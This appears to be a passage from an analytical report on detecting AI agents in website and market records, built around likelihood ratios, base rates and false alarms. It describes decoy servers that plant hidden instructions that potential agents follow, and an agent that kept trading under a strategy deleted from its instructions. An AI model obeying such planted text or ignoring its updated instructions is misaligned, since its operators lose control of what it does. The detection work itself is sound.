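Classifying an individual actor requires repeated trials because one visit can't reveal a difference between the two conditions. Suppose an account visits the second shop after six of ten removals and after one of ten ordinary visits. If removals made no difference, six or more of those seven visits would follow a removal only about 3% of the time. That is fairly good evidence for one account, but a company that tested 1,000 accounts like this one could expect about 30 to produce such a result by chance.

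Observers who don't have two shops can use real failures. When one hotel-booking site goes offline, a content-delivery network can check which of that site's visitors start searching for the same dates on another site. It should compare their number with the number who visit both sites on an ordinary day, since many travelers compare prices anyway.

### Software and people that look similar

Price-comparison services visit hundreds of shops but do the same thing in each, so their effective number of task types is close to 1 with sensible categories. Travel aggregators, which search many airlines and hotels for a customer, are closer to agents because they carry the customer's dates and destination from site to site. They also show flights from other airlines if one doesn't answer. But an aggregator normally sends all its requests at about the same time, before it knows which will fail. An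 agent that persists after a failure makes its second request later, and may change it based on what it learned.

Integration platforms connect separate programs so that an event in one triggers actions in others. When a customer submits an order form, for example, the platform might add a row to a spreadsheet, create an invoice and notify the warehouse. These sequences carry information across programs, and a business may set up dozens of them. The platform's servers also act for many businesses, so an observer who links activity by network address would see a huge variety of tasks. Separating the businesses and looking for repeated sequences should expose most of these cases, but it won't reveal when a business has placed an agent inside one of its sequences, which many platforms now allow.

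RPA programs can also work across several applications. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate Windows computers, distinguishes linear sequences across applications from tasks in which the next action depends on what the agent finds. Copying a figure from an email into a spreadsheet and then into a report is linear, and RPA can do it reliably. Working across applications is therefore poor evidence of an agent. Conditional behavior is somewhat better evidence, but programmers often write simple conditions into RPA, such as sending any invoice over $1,000 to a manager.

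Shared office accounts are perhaps the hardest case. Five employees and several scripts may use one login for a supplier's website. Together they will perform many kinds of task, combine them in new ways and try other suppliers when something is out of stock. The scripts will also leave clear signs of automation in the record. As with a session that passes from a person to software, the record points to an agent only if the automated steps themselves show variety and persistence. If a script downloads invoices every night and people do everything else by hand during the day, no agent is using the account.

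An ordinary person also passes every test in this section, so telling agents from people requires other markers, such as pointer movements or typing speed.

### The cost to privacy

An observer who links sessions to find a few agents has to collect records on everyone, and most of those records will be about people. Linked records can reveal far more than separate ones. In one *Odysseys* task, a user who may need knee ligament surgery wants a list of ten New York surgeons who perform it. Each hospital's website would log one visit to a staff page, but a company that linked all ten visits could infer the visitor's medical condition.

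Researchers who study such data take precautions that an ordinary observer might not. Jang and colleagues used histories from people who had agreed to share them, removed personal details from the tasks and did not release the histories. The Comet study excluded incognito sessions and people who had opted out of having their data kept for training. Software labelled descriptions of the requests, and the researchers published only totals. Anthropic has called for research into ways to link an agent's requests while protecting privacy.

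Replacing names with random codes helps only a little, because a person's combination of sites and times may be enough to identify them. Linking less is safer. An observer could calculate each actor's effective number of task types, keep that figure and delete the underlying record. The observer could also link only accounts that already show signs of automation, but then more of the privacy loss would fall on screen-reader users and others who are wrongly flagged.

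The two shops could avoid linking by randomizing hours instead of visitors. In randomly chosen hours, the first shop would not sell the cartridge to anyone, and the second shop would count the automated visitors that searched for it. If the count rose in those hours, some automated visitors must be taking their goals from one shop to the other. The company would learn roughly how many, but not which ones.

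## Telling agents from trading scripts in market records

A trading account usually does only one kind of task, so its record gives little evidence of whether a general-purpose agent runs it. But market records are often more precise than a shop's log, and researchers have long used them to sort traders by behavior.

### What the records contain

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a certain amount. A limit order also sets the worst price the trader will accept, while a market order takes the best price available. How much an observer can learn about orders and trades depends on who the observer is.

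| Observer | What it can see |
|---|---|
| The public | Prices and sizes of waiting orders and completed trades, usually without names |
| A regulator with trade data | Time, price, size, and the buyer's and seller's accounts |
| The exchange | All of this, plus changes, cancellations and orders that never led to a trade |
| Anyone, on a public blockchain | Every transaction that a given wallet sends |

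With account identifiers, an analyst can calculate how an account's holdings change by adding its purchases and subtracting its sales. The result leaves out anything the trader already owned or holds elsewhere. Without identifiers, the analyst can still group similar orders, as *ClusterLOB* (2025) does, but can't follow one trader from order to order.

A trading script uses a rule to turn inputs into orders. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report on a well-known example. On May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program's sales target was 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, including its own trades. The rule did not take price into account, and the program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes while the market fell rapidly.

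### Speed, long hours and news

Scripts normally trade fast, so a very fast account is not necessarily an AI. In the days before that crash, about 15 accounts together made six trades a second. The language-model agents in the experiments described below made decisions minutes apart. An account that responds to price changes within milliseconds is therefore unlikely to be consulting a language model before each order, although an agent could have written the script that places the orders.

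Trading around the clock is equally ordinary for a script, which can run for as long as its computer does. The E-mini market was already open all day in 2010, except for a 15-minute maintenance break.

Scripts also react to news. Kirilenko and colleagues mention that some E-mini traders may have followed a "news arbitrage" strategy, buying when news indicators are positive and selling when they are negative. A script can do this without understanding language if the news arrives as a number. For example, it might buy whenever the official inflation figure is at least 0.2 points below the forecast.

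### Sorting accounts by volume and holdings

Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts using records from the day of the crash and the three days before it. They first looked for intermediaries, which buy and sell all day but hold little. To qualify, an account had to meet three conditions over the three days before the crash.

1. It traded at least 10 contracts on one of the days.
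2. Its holdings at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its daily volume.
3. Its holdings at the end of each minute typically stayed within 0.5% of its daily volume from where they finished the day.

An account that traded 2,000 contracts a day could therefore end the day holding up to 100, and its holdings during the day could typically differ from that closing amount by no more than 10. The researchers called the 16 intermediaries with the most trades High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers.

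The researchers sorted the other accounts separately for each day. Those that traded fewer than 10 contracts were Small Traders. Larger accounts whose holdings rose or fell by at least 15% of their volume were Fundamental Buyers or Sellers, and the rest were Opportunistic Traders. The researchers warn that the cutoffs may need adjusting for other markets.

These categories describe what an account did, and only sometimes suggest how it made its decisions. A High Frequency Trader made a trade every two or three seconds on average, so software was almost certainly placing the orders. But the Fundamental Seller category would include the mutual fund's program, a pension manager who decided to sell after a meeting, and an agent that sold for its own reasons.

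Any such classification is hard to check because real market data rarely include labels. *Classifying and Clustering Trading Agents* (2025) avoids this problem by using an artificial market with 15 known kinds of investor. They include fundamentalists, who compare a price with an estimate of what the asset is worth, and chartists, who look for patterns in past prices. A person, a script or a general-purpose agent could follow either strategy, so even a perfect classification by strategy would not show which of them was trading.

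### Language models with money to trade

The startup Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies in a contest called Alpha Arena, which ended in November 2025. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts for betting on a price, often with borrowed money. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the contest software called each model every two to three minutes and gave all six the same instructions and the same kinds of numerical market data, but no news. Each model could bet on a rise, bet on a fall, hold or close its position.

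In trial runs, Grok 4 held its positions longest, Gemini 2.5 Pro traded most often, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely bet on falling prices. However, seemingly trivial changes to the prompt had large effects, and the models' rankings varied from run to run.

One trade shows how little of an agent's activity appears in market records. Claude bought bitcoin with a target price of $111,000 and held it for 15 hours and 44 minutes. In that time the harness called the model 443 times, and the model chose to hold each time. The position closed automatically when bitcoin reached the target. The market record would contain one purchase and one sale, as it would if a simple script had bought bitcoin and set a target.

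Nof1 later ran four two-week contests in which eight models traded US technology stocks. ThinkAdvisor (2026), republishing a Bloomberg article, reports that Grok 4.20 made 158 trades in its best contest, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. Because language models differ so much in how often they trade, trade frequency alone is a poor way to recognize them.

The same model can also trade very differently in another market. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a prediction market where a contract pays $1 if a stated event happens. The models made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes for 57 days. For the last four weeks, they also traded on Polymarket, another prediction market.

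| Model | Trades on Kalshi (57 days) | Trades on Polymarket (four weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 155 |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 127 |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | 18 |
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 95 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 0 |

Claude was the most active model on Kalshi but only the fourth most active on Polymarket. The harness may explain much of the difference, because the models chose from a fixed list of markets on Kalshi but could search for any market on Polymarket. The list also made the agents look specialized. Weather bets made up 71% to 97% of the positions each model held until the outcome was known, so an observer could easily have mistaken these general-purpose models for weather-trading scripts.

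The models differed in how long they kept their bets, each holding between 17% and 49% of its positions until the outcome and closing the rest early. The researchers call such habits "behavioral signatures", but they didn't test whether someone who saw only the trades could name the model or tell it apart from a script.

### Agents on a trading platform

Much larger groups of agents have traded on platforms where users choose the settings. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, studied two such groups. One had 3,505 accounts that traded cryptocurrency tokens with real money for 21 days. The other had 91 to 117 agents active at a time, mostly trading with simulated money at live prices.

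The researchers compared the second group with retail traders (those trading on their own account) on the exchange that supplied the prices. The agents held a position for a median of 2.05 hours and the retail traders for 2.18 hours, so holding time would hardly help an observer tell them apart. About 78% of the agents' new positions were bets on a rise, compared with 60% of the retail traders', so a new position from one of these agents is only 1.3 times as likely to be a bet on a rise (0.78 / 0.60). Some of the retail traders may have been using scripts, so this compares the agents with ordinary accounts, not strictly with people.

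The agents also had habits one would expect from a script. Their median leverage, the size of a position relative to the money put down for it, was 5 in both calm and volatile markets, and it depended mostly on a risk setting that users chose in advance. The platform's display, which listed the three tokens that had risen most, also influenced what the agents bought. They bought the third-ranked token 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not listed. An observer who knew about the display might use this pattern to recognize the platform, but a script that bought from the same list would produce the same pattern.

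### Consistency across repeated runs

A script without random steps makes the same trades whenever it gets the same data. In *AlphaForgeBench*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do too. Each model went through a year of daily bitcoin prices five times, choosing to buy, sell or hold each day, and the researchers compared every pair of runs. They repeated the experiment at two settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. At a temperature of 0, the output should in principle always be the same.

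| Model | Agreement at temperature 0 | Agreement at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% on average | 81% on average |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84% on average | 68% on average |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76% on average | 73% on average |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36–48% | 32–41% |

Even the higher agreement figures are weaker evidence than they look, because traders that usually hold will often agree by chance. Gemini 3 Flash held about 80% of the time. If it bought and sold 10% of the time each, two traders choosing independently at those rates would agree on 66% of days (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²).

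Barton and colleagues found similar instability when they gave models the same market situation three times and required them to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of situations, and two Qwen 3.7 models changed theirs in roughly 90% to 95%.

An outside observer can't use this difference directly because a live market never repeats itself exactly. Comparing accounts that seem to have one controller may help, since copies of a script should place the same orders while copies of an agent may begin to place different ones. But copies of a script can also differ if its programmer added random delays, and agents sometimes make the same trade at about the same time. In Barton and colleagues' first group, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour.

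Inconsistency also disappears if the agent writes a trading script and lets it run. In the main part of *AlphaForgeBench*, models wrote code for trading strategies, and each program made the same trades whenever it received the same data.

Profit is no better as a marker. *Zero alpha* simulated a script that randomly traded the same cryptocurrencies as the models in Alpha Arena, with similar leverage and frequency. The script did as well as the contest's best model about 10% of the time. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models in 91 simulated runs and found that the models' decisions were no better than picking random stocks from the same sector. Typical investing mistakes don't show that a person is trading either. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that language models also tend to sell winning investments too early and keep losing ones too long.

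### Reacting to text that no feed encodes

A more promising marker is trading on information that exists only as ordinary writing. Suppose a small manufacturer posts a scanned letter on its website saying that its main factory will close. No data service has turned the letter into a number, yet four minutes after it is posted, an account sells its shares in the company. To rule out coincidence, an analyst would need several such events and a comparison with the account's trades at similar times on other days. The analyst would also need to check that the account sold before the price fell, because a script that only follows prices might sell after other traders had read the letter and driven the price down.

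People who read the letter would pass this test, and so would some funds that use a language model only to score news. Such a fund's program might follow a fixed workflow in which it sends each new document to a language model, gets back a score from −1 to 1, and sells whenever the score is below −0.6. ThinkAdvisor reports that funds that trade by mathematical rules already use language models to interpret news, though people generally remain involved in trades with real money.

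A model may also make more of the decision without controlling the whole process. In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), a model decides whether a simulated trader buys or sells, and fixed rules set the order's price. The trader's orders could respond to almost any text the program passed to the model.

An announcement that calls for something other than a trade would be more informative. For example, the issuer of a digital token might tell holders to fill in a form by Friday to exchange their tokens for new ones. The news-scoring program can only buy or sell, but an agent with a browser could complete the form. A person could too, and an agent without access to the announcement would not know to do so. The models in Alpha Arena's first season received only numbers, so they would have failed every such test.

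### Changing strategy without a new release

An agent can change its approach without a programmer updating its code. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), simulated traders run by language models reviewed their results every ten trading days and decided whether to switch trading styles. In a real market, an observer might see an account stop following price trends and start buying shares that had fallen.

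However, outsiders rarely know when a trading firm installs new software, so they usually can't tell whether a change in strategy came with a release. Even if the firm shared its release dates, a script could contain both strategies and a rule for switching between them, such as using the second when prices become volatile. Programs that retrain themselves on recent data also change their behavior without a new release. A person may also have changed a setting, like the risk setting on Barton and colleagues' platform.

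A script can trade very differently when its inputs change, even if its rule stays the same. If trading volume rises from 10,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute, a program like the mutual fund's, which sells 9% of volume, will increase its sales from 900 to 4,500 contracts a minute. An observer might think that the seller had panicked.

Agents can also fail to change when they should. One of Barton and colleagues' agents opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that had been deleted from its instructions, and still cited that strategy three weeks later. To an observer, the agent would look like a script that nobody had updated.

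### Trading mixed with other business

A trader that also buys services, hires people and writes to suppliers does a wider range of things than a trading script, but the exchange won't see most of those other activities.

A public blockchain reveals more because one wallet can both trade and make payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) examined 605 wallets linked to registered AI agents and sorted their transactions by the instructions attached to them. This method can separate trades from loans, but a plain transfer has no such instructions, so it might be a payment to a freelancer or a transfer to the owner's other wallet. Some of the wallets were the owners' addresses, so people may have sent some of the transactions.

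Apparent purchases can also be fake. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) studied x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. Because its genuine customers are automated, regular timing and high volume are no longer signs of fake activity. A shared source of funds for many wallets is also weak evidence, since legitimate companies fund their customers' agents this way. Money returning from the seller to the wallet that funded the buyers is a better sign. Analysts should exclude purchases that show this pattern before counting kinds of task.

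Even genuine purchases may come from a script or a person rather than an agent. A trading program could pay automatically for market data and computer time every month. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet lets software make payments without human approval but does not make the software autonomous. A small business owner may also pay wages by hand from the account that a trading script uses.

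### Two accounts with similar trades

Suppose accounts A and B each start June with $10,000 and make 30 trades in the cryptocurrency ether. They trade at similar times and in similar sizes, and hold each position for about two hours. A belongs to a fund whose program uses a language model to score news. B belongs to an agent told to increase the balance and keep costs down.

| Date | Account A | Account B |
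|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Pays $200 for market data | Pays $200 for market data |
| June 9 | Stops trading for three hours when the data service fails | Also stops, then writes to three other suppliers and buys data from the cheapest |
| June 17, morning | No activity outside the market | Hires a translator for $40 to check a Korean regulator's notice |
| June 17, afternoon | Sells its ether when an English report on the notice appears | Sells its ether two minutes after the translator replies, 20 minutes before A |

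The exchange sees two accounts that paused on June 9 and sold on June 17. If an agent and a news-scoring program are about equally likely to make each account's trades, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the exchange has learned almost nothing about which account belongs to the agent.

An analyst with the payment and email records would see that B found a new supplier after the old one failed, and that its sale followed the translator's answer. A fixed news-scoring program does neither. But a person running such a program could have written the emails and hired the translator, so the analyst would also need signs that those steps were automated. If B sent a detailed reply to every supplier's email within 20 seconds, day and night, it would be much less likely that a person wrote them.

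Account A's record would also fit an agent whose owner wanted it only to trade.

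## Calculating the false alarms and combining the markers

An analyst who suspects that an agent runs an account like B also has to consider how rare agent-run accounts are. If agents run only one in 10,000 trading accounts, a test that wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 100 false alarms for every agent-run account it could catch.

### Bayes' rule and the base-rate fallacy

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged actor really is an agent, which is the marker's precision:

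precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

The numerator is the share of all actors that are flagged agents, and the denominator is the share that the marker flags, rightly or wrongly.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* illustrates the rule with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 9,999 also test positive, so only about 1% of the people who test positive have the disease. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

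Axelsson applied the same reasoning to software that searches computer logs for intrusions. In the example, a small office's computers write a million log records a day. The office has two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are evidence of an intrusion.

| Share of intrusions detected | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 67% |
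| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Missing 30% of the intrusions hardly changes the precision, but a hundredfold increase in the false-alarm rate sharply lowers it. Axelsson expects that a security officer who gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones will soon ignore them all. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm much sooner, when about half its warnings are false.

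### How common agents are

*Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) reports 9.8 million visitors to websites over 30 days. About 0.2% (19,600) were AI assistants browsing for a person, and 44% (about 4.3 million) were bots, which leaves nearly 5.5 million people.

Packer sells the detection service that produced these figures, and its few dozen customers probably have more trouble with bots than most sites do. The service looks for known assistants, such as Meta's Muse, in browsers that run JavaScript. It could easily count an undeclared agent built with Browser Use as a bot or a person. If 1% of the visitors counted as bots were such agents, that would add 43,000 agents, more than twice as many as Packer found.

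Other counts also suggest that agents are rare, but they measure different things.

Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* covers more than 5,000 sites, where bots make 35% of visits. It lists the most active types of bot, down to one with 0.2% of bot traffic, and browser-based agents are not among them. The security company DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026. Two of Meta's crawlers made about half of them, according to *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026). Browser-based agents made 58.2 million requests in September, or about 0.7% of the quarter's monthly average.

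The share can be far lower at a particular service. Glazier (2026), in *2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes a beauty retailer that receives over 150 million API requests a day, fewer than 100 of them from agents using protocols designed for purchases by agents. That figure would not include agents that used the ordinary website.

Agents' share of traffic is also changing quickly. DataDome's count of requests from browser-based agents rose from 12.5 million in August to 58.2 million in September, partly because Muse became fully available. An analyst should therefore use a recent base rate, preferably from the same site.

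### False alarms among 9.8 million visitors

In *Proof-of-Agentness*, which compared scripts and agents in one shop, logistic regression caught every agent but labelled 47 of 360 bot visits as agents. At the same error rates on the real sites in Packer's count, it would flag all 19,600 agents and about 563,000 bots. Its precision would be about 3%, compared with 82% in the experiment.

The random forest made no errors on the same 360 bot visits, but its true error rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent visits is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). With 360 visits, an error rate of up to about 0.8% is plausible. At 0.8%, Packer's bots would produce 36,000 false alarms, and only about 35% of flagged visitors would be agents.

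Even this bound is too optimistic because the 360 visits came from only five programs, and repeated visits by one program tend to resemble each other. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent visits as

n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Here m is the number of visits per program (72) and r is the correlation between visits by the same program. If r is 0.5, the 360 visits are equivalent to about 10 independent ones, and an error rate of up to 26% is plausible. If every visit by a program gets the same label, they are equivalent to only five, and the limit rises to 45%. The programs also weren't a random sample of the bots on the web, so the true rate could lie outside these limits.

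There is even less evidence about people. All the classifiers recognized the 24 human test visits, but only four people made those visits. Even if the visits were independent, an error rate of about 12% would be plausible. At that rate, the classifiers would flag more than 600,000 people in Packer's count. The real figure is probably lower, but the experiment can't rule out one that high.

To reach 90% precision on Packer's sites, a marker that caught every agent could flag no more than about 2,200 of the 9.78 million bots and people, a false-positive rate of 0.02%. Showing that a marker is this accurate would require testing it on about 13,500 independent visits by bots and people without a single false alarm.

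An analyst who only wants to count the agents can subtract the expected false alarms from the number of flags, without having to classify each individual correctly. But they need to know the false-positive rate very precisely, because an error of one percentage point in the rate for bots changes the result by 43,000, more than twice the number of agents in Packer's count.

### One in a million

The decoy servers that Reworr and Volkov ran had an even lower base rate. They recorded eight potential agents in 8,130,731 interaction attempts, about one in a million. A marker with Axelsson's demanding false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would flag about 81 of the other attempts, about ten times the number of potential agents.

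The test with hidden instructions did much better than that. Only eight attempts passed it, so at most one attempt in a million was a false alarm. But the count alone isn't enough to calculate the test's precision, and at least one of the eight was probably a person.

The estimate of one in a million also depends on how often agents follow the test's instructions. If only one attacking agent in ten followed them, there were about 80 agents, or one in 100,000.

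### The markers compared

The table gives the share of agents that show each marker and the share of look-alikes that do. Figures marked "measured" come from the experiments described earlier. Those marked "judgment" are rough ranges based on how each kind of software works, and an analyst should replace them with measurements where possible.

| Marker | Evidence of | Main look-alikes | Agents that show it | Look-alikes that show it |
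|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of a known agent product | Automation | Scripts with the same tools; people on the same computer | 80–99% (judgment) | 20–100% of scripts with the same tools (judgment) |
| Mouse, keyboard and page traces | Automation, and partly the choice of steps | Browser scripts; RPA; people who use screen readers | 97–100% (measured) | 0–13% of bot visits (measured); 1–30% of screen-reader users (judgment) |
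| Longer pauses before harder choices | Processing between steps | Fixed workflows with a language model; people | 40–80% (judgment) | 2–10% of scripts, 30–70% of workflows (judgment) |
| Regular activity over days | A timer | Scheduled scripts | 10–50% (judgment) | 60–95% (judgment) |
| Text that a detector labels as AI-written | Language-model use | People who use chatbots; fixed workflows | 82% to nearly 100% (measured on models' text) | 0–4% of published authors' passages, 38–64% of lightly edited abstracts (measured) |
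| Correct answer to a question about a long report | Language-model use | Fixed workflows; people | 85–100% (measured) | 4–21% of simple scripts (measured); 85–100% of workflows that send it to a model (judgment) |
| Following hidden instructions | Language-model use | Curious people | 0–30% (judgment) | At most one in a million attempts on decoy servers (measured) |
| Admitting to AI use when asked | Language-model use | People who had a chatbot's help | 97% of completed surveys (measured) | 20–80% (judgment) |
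| Success after a page changes | Adaptive goal pursuit | Self-healing automation; people | 50–85% (judgment) | 5–20% of brittle scripts, 40–80% of self-healing automation (judgment) |
| Correct answer to a new required question | Language-model use and adaptation | Fixed workflows; people | 50–90% (judgment) | 1–10% of scripts, 20–60% of workflows (judgment) |
| Many kinds of task in a month | Generality | Shared office accounts; bundles of scripts | 20–70% (judgment) | 50–90% of shared accounts (judgment) |
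| Taking a goal to another site | Adaptive goal pursuit | Scripts with a backup supplier; people | 30–70% (judgment) | 50–100% of such scripts (judgment) |
| Trading on text that no data service has encoded | Language-model use | Funds that score news; people | 20–70% if the agent can see the text (judgment) | 50–90% of news-scoring programs (judgment) |
| Doing something other than trading when an announcement requires it | Adaptation and some generality | People | 20–60% if the agent has the tools (judgment) | Under 1% of trading programs (judgment) |

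Nearly every marker appears about as often in some other kind of actor as it does in agents. But these look-alikes differ from marker to marker, so one marker can rule out actors that another does not.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is easier to apply to several markers when it is written in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ …

Each LR is a likelihood ratio for agents against the same alternative. In Packer's count, the odds of an agent against a bot start at 1 to 220. Logistic regression flags 100% of agents and 13% of bots, so its flag has a ratio of 7.7. A correct answer to the language challenge has a ratio of 4.6 against the better script. Suppose the visitor also answers a new required question, which 70% of agents and 5% of scripts would do, for a ratio of 14. Multiplying the three ratios gives about 490, which raises the odds to 490 to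 220, a 69% probability that the visitor is an agent.

The same visitor could be a fixed workflow that sends every question to a language model. The challenge has a ratio of about 1 against that alternative, and the new question might have a ratio of only 2, so the evidence that rules out most scripts would do little to rule out such a workflow.

Analysts can multiply the ratios only if the markers are independent both among agents and among the alternatives. Markers that share a cause are not independent. For example, clicks without pointer movement and clicks that last under two milliseconds can both come from the browser-control library Playwright. Suppose every agent and 10% of scripts use it, and nothing else produces either marker. Each marker then has a ratio of 10, and multiplying the two ratios gives 100. But every script that shows one marker also shows the other, so the correct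 ratio for the pair is still 10.

The correct way to add a second marker is to ask how often it appears among actors that already show the first:

LR(A and B) = LR(A) × P(B | agent, A) / P(B | alternative, A)

In the Playwright example, both probabilities in the fraction are 1, so the second marker adds no evidence. An analyst with enough labelled visits can measure these probabilities directly. An analyst without enough labelled visits is safer using only one marker from each group with a common cause, such as one for page traces and one for recovery.

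A trained classifier avoids some of this double counting because it is trained on all its features together, but its scores still need correcting for the base rate. For passive evidence, *Proof-of-Agentness* proposes a score equal to the classifier's estimated probability multiplied by 100. The classifiers used class weights in training, which typically make each class count equally. A score of 95 would therefore correspond to odds of 19 to 1 in favor of an agent if agents and bots were equally common. With 220 bots for every agent, the odds are 19 to 220, a probability of about 8%.

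### Screening in stages

Half a million flags are too many for a person to review, so a site can apply a marker that is easy to check to every visitor, probe only the visitors it flags, and send the remaining cases to a reviewer.

A site with a million visitors a month, in the same proportions as Packer's, would have 2,000 agents, 440,000 bots and 558,000 people. Suppose 4,000 of the bots are fixed workflows that use a language model and the rest are scripts.

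1. **Page traces.** The site checks every visit. It flags 97% of agents and 13% of bots, which are the worst results among the classifiers in *Proof-of-Agentness*, and an assumed 0.5% of people.
2. **A new required question.** Flagged visitors have to answer it, and the site counts an answer only if the steps that produced it also look automated. Assume that 70% of agents pass, along with 2% of scripts, 30% of workflows and 10% of the people still under suspicion.
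3. **A moved form.** Assume that 70% of the remaining agents find it, as do 10% of scripts, 10% of workflows and 80% of people.
4. **Human review.** Assume that a reviewer confirms 90% of the agents and wrongly confirms 20% of the others.

| After | Agents | Scripts | Workflows | People | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 2,000 | 436,000 | 4,000 | 558,000 | 0.2% |
| Page traces | 1,940 | 56,680 | 520 | 2,790 | 3% |
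| New question | 1,358 | 1,134 | 156 | 279 | 46% |
| Moved form | 951 | 113 | 16 | 223 | 73% |
| Human review | 856 | 23 | 3 | 45 | 92% |

The reviewer sees 1,303 cases instead of nearly 62,000. At ten minutes each, that takes about 217 hours, compared with more than 10,000. But the site catches only 43% of its agents, because each stage misses some of them.

Scripts that pass the question are probably better built than most, so a higher share of them should also find the moved form. Someone whose dictation software looked automated in one step will probably look automated in the next. Reusing the question's pass rates for the moved form would ignore both effects and raise the calculated precision before review from 73% to 91%.

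The final precision still depends on the base rate. It would be about 55% with 200 agents instead of 2,000, and about 99% with 20,000.

### One account from start to finish

Suppose one of the 1,303 cases is an account that orders paper and toner for an office. Before the review, the chance that it belongs to an agent is 73%. The most likely alternative, at 17%, is a person with unusual input software.

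The reviewer first finds that the account's sessions over the past month were spread evenly across day and night. Suppose that 30% of agents, 50% of scripts and workflows, and 2% of people would show this pattern. The reviewer then finds that when the usual toner was out of stock, the account wrote to the help desk to ask whether another cartridge would fit the office's printer, and ordered it after getting a reply. Assume that 20% of agents, 0.2% of scripts, 1% of workflows and 30% of people would have done this.

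| Explanation | Cases before review | After the activity pattern | After the help-desk exchange | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 951 | 285.3 | 57.1 | 97.4% |
| Script | 113 | 56.5 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Fixed workflow | 16 | 8.0 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Person | 223 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 2.3% |

Each number is the previous one multiplied by the share of that group that would behave this way. The activity pattern nearly rules out a person but makes a script relatively more likely. The message then makes a script very unlikely.

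This calculation leaves out accounts from offices where a script places the orders at night and an employee writes to the help desk. If the cases included 20 such accounts, half were active around the clock, and 30% of those sent the message, they would add 3 cases to the final column, and the probability of an agent would fall from 97% to 93%. The reviewer could test this explanation by checking whether the message and the order that followed it show the same signs of automation.

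### When the labels are wrong

All these calculations rely on error rates measured on actors whose identity the analyst knows. Visitors to a public website often describe themselves falsely, so their self-descriptions are unreliable as labels.

*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports data from the security company Cequence. In one week of October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular AI agent. All of them were failed sign-in attempts by attackers using stolen usernames and passwords. Cequence counted 281,627 genuine agent visits across five industries that week. If an analyst combined the two sets and trusted the names, about 60% of the visits labeled "agent" would be from an ordinary attack program.

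Such a collection would make a good marker look poor. A marker that flags 95% of agents and 5% of attack programs would flag only 41% of this mixture. A classifier trained on the mixture could learn that repeated failed logins are typical of agents.

The opposite mistake also occurs. The day after a large company launched a personal agent in September, a telecom company began receiving automated visits that seemed to come from an ordinary desktop browser. Within three weeks, this traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, passed a second security check, read bills and put devices in shopping carts.

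After a browser update, almost all of this traffic switched to the new version within 48 hours, while the company's customers took about two weeks. That suggests one operator was updating many cloud browsers at once. A company that runs thousands of scrapers in the cloud could produce the same jump, so the jump is evidence of central control but doesn't distinguish an agent from scrapers. The launch date and the variety of tasks make an agent the more likely explanation here.

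If an analyst had labelled those visits as human, any agents the marker flagged among them would count as false alarms. Suppose a marker flags 0.1% of people and 95% of agents. If 1% of the human sample are unrecognized agents, the marker's false-positive rate will appear to be about 1%, ten times the true figure.

False names are also common among crawlers. HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) found that 5.7% of requests under the names of well-known AI crawlers were fake. The share was 16.5% for ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's software uses when it fetches pages for its users. Much of the fake ChatGPT-User traffic came from the same Microsoft cloud network as the real traffic, sometimes from addresses right next to OpenAI's published ones.

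In August 2026, GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, found six AI crawler names in use at 824 addresses, none of them in the ranges published by the crawlers' companies. The visitors were looking for files that contain passwords and access keys. One used the name Google-Extended, which no real crawler sends. Almost all these visits had the same "Web Crawler" label in GreyNoise's data as real crawlers, so an analyst who relied on the label would have confused them with real crawlers.

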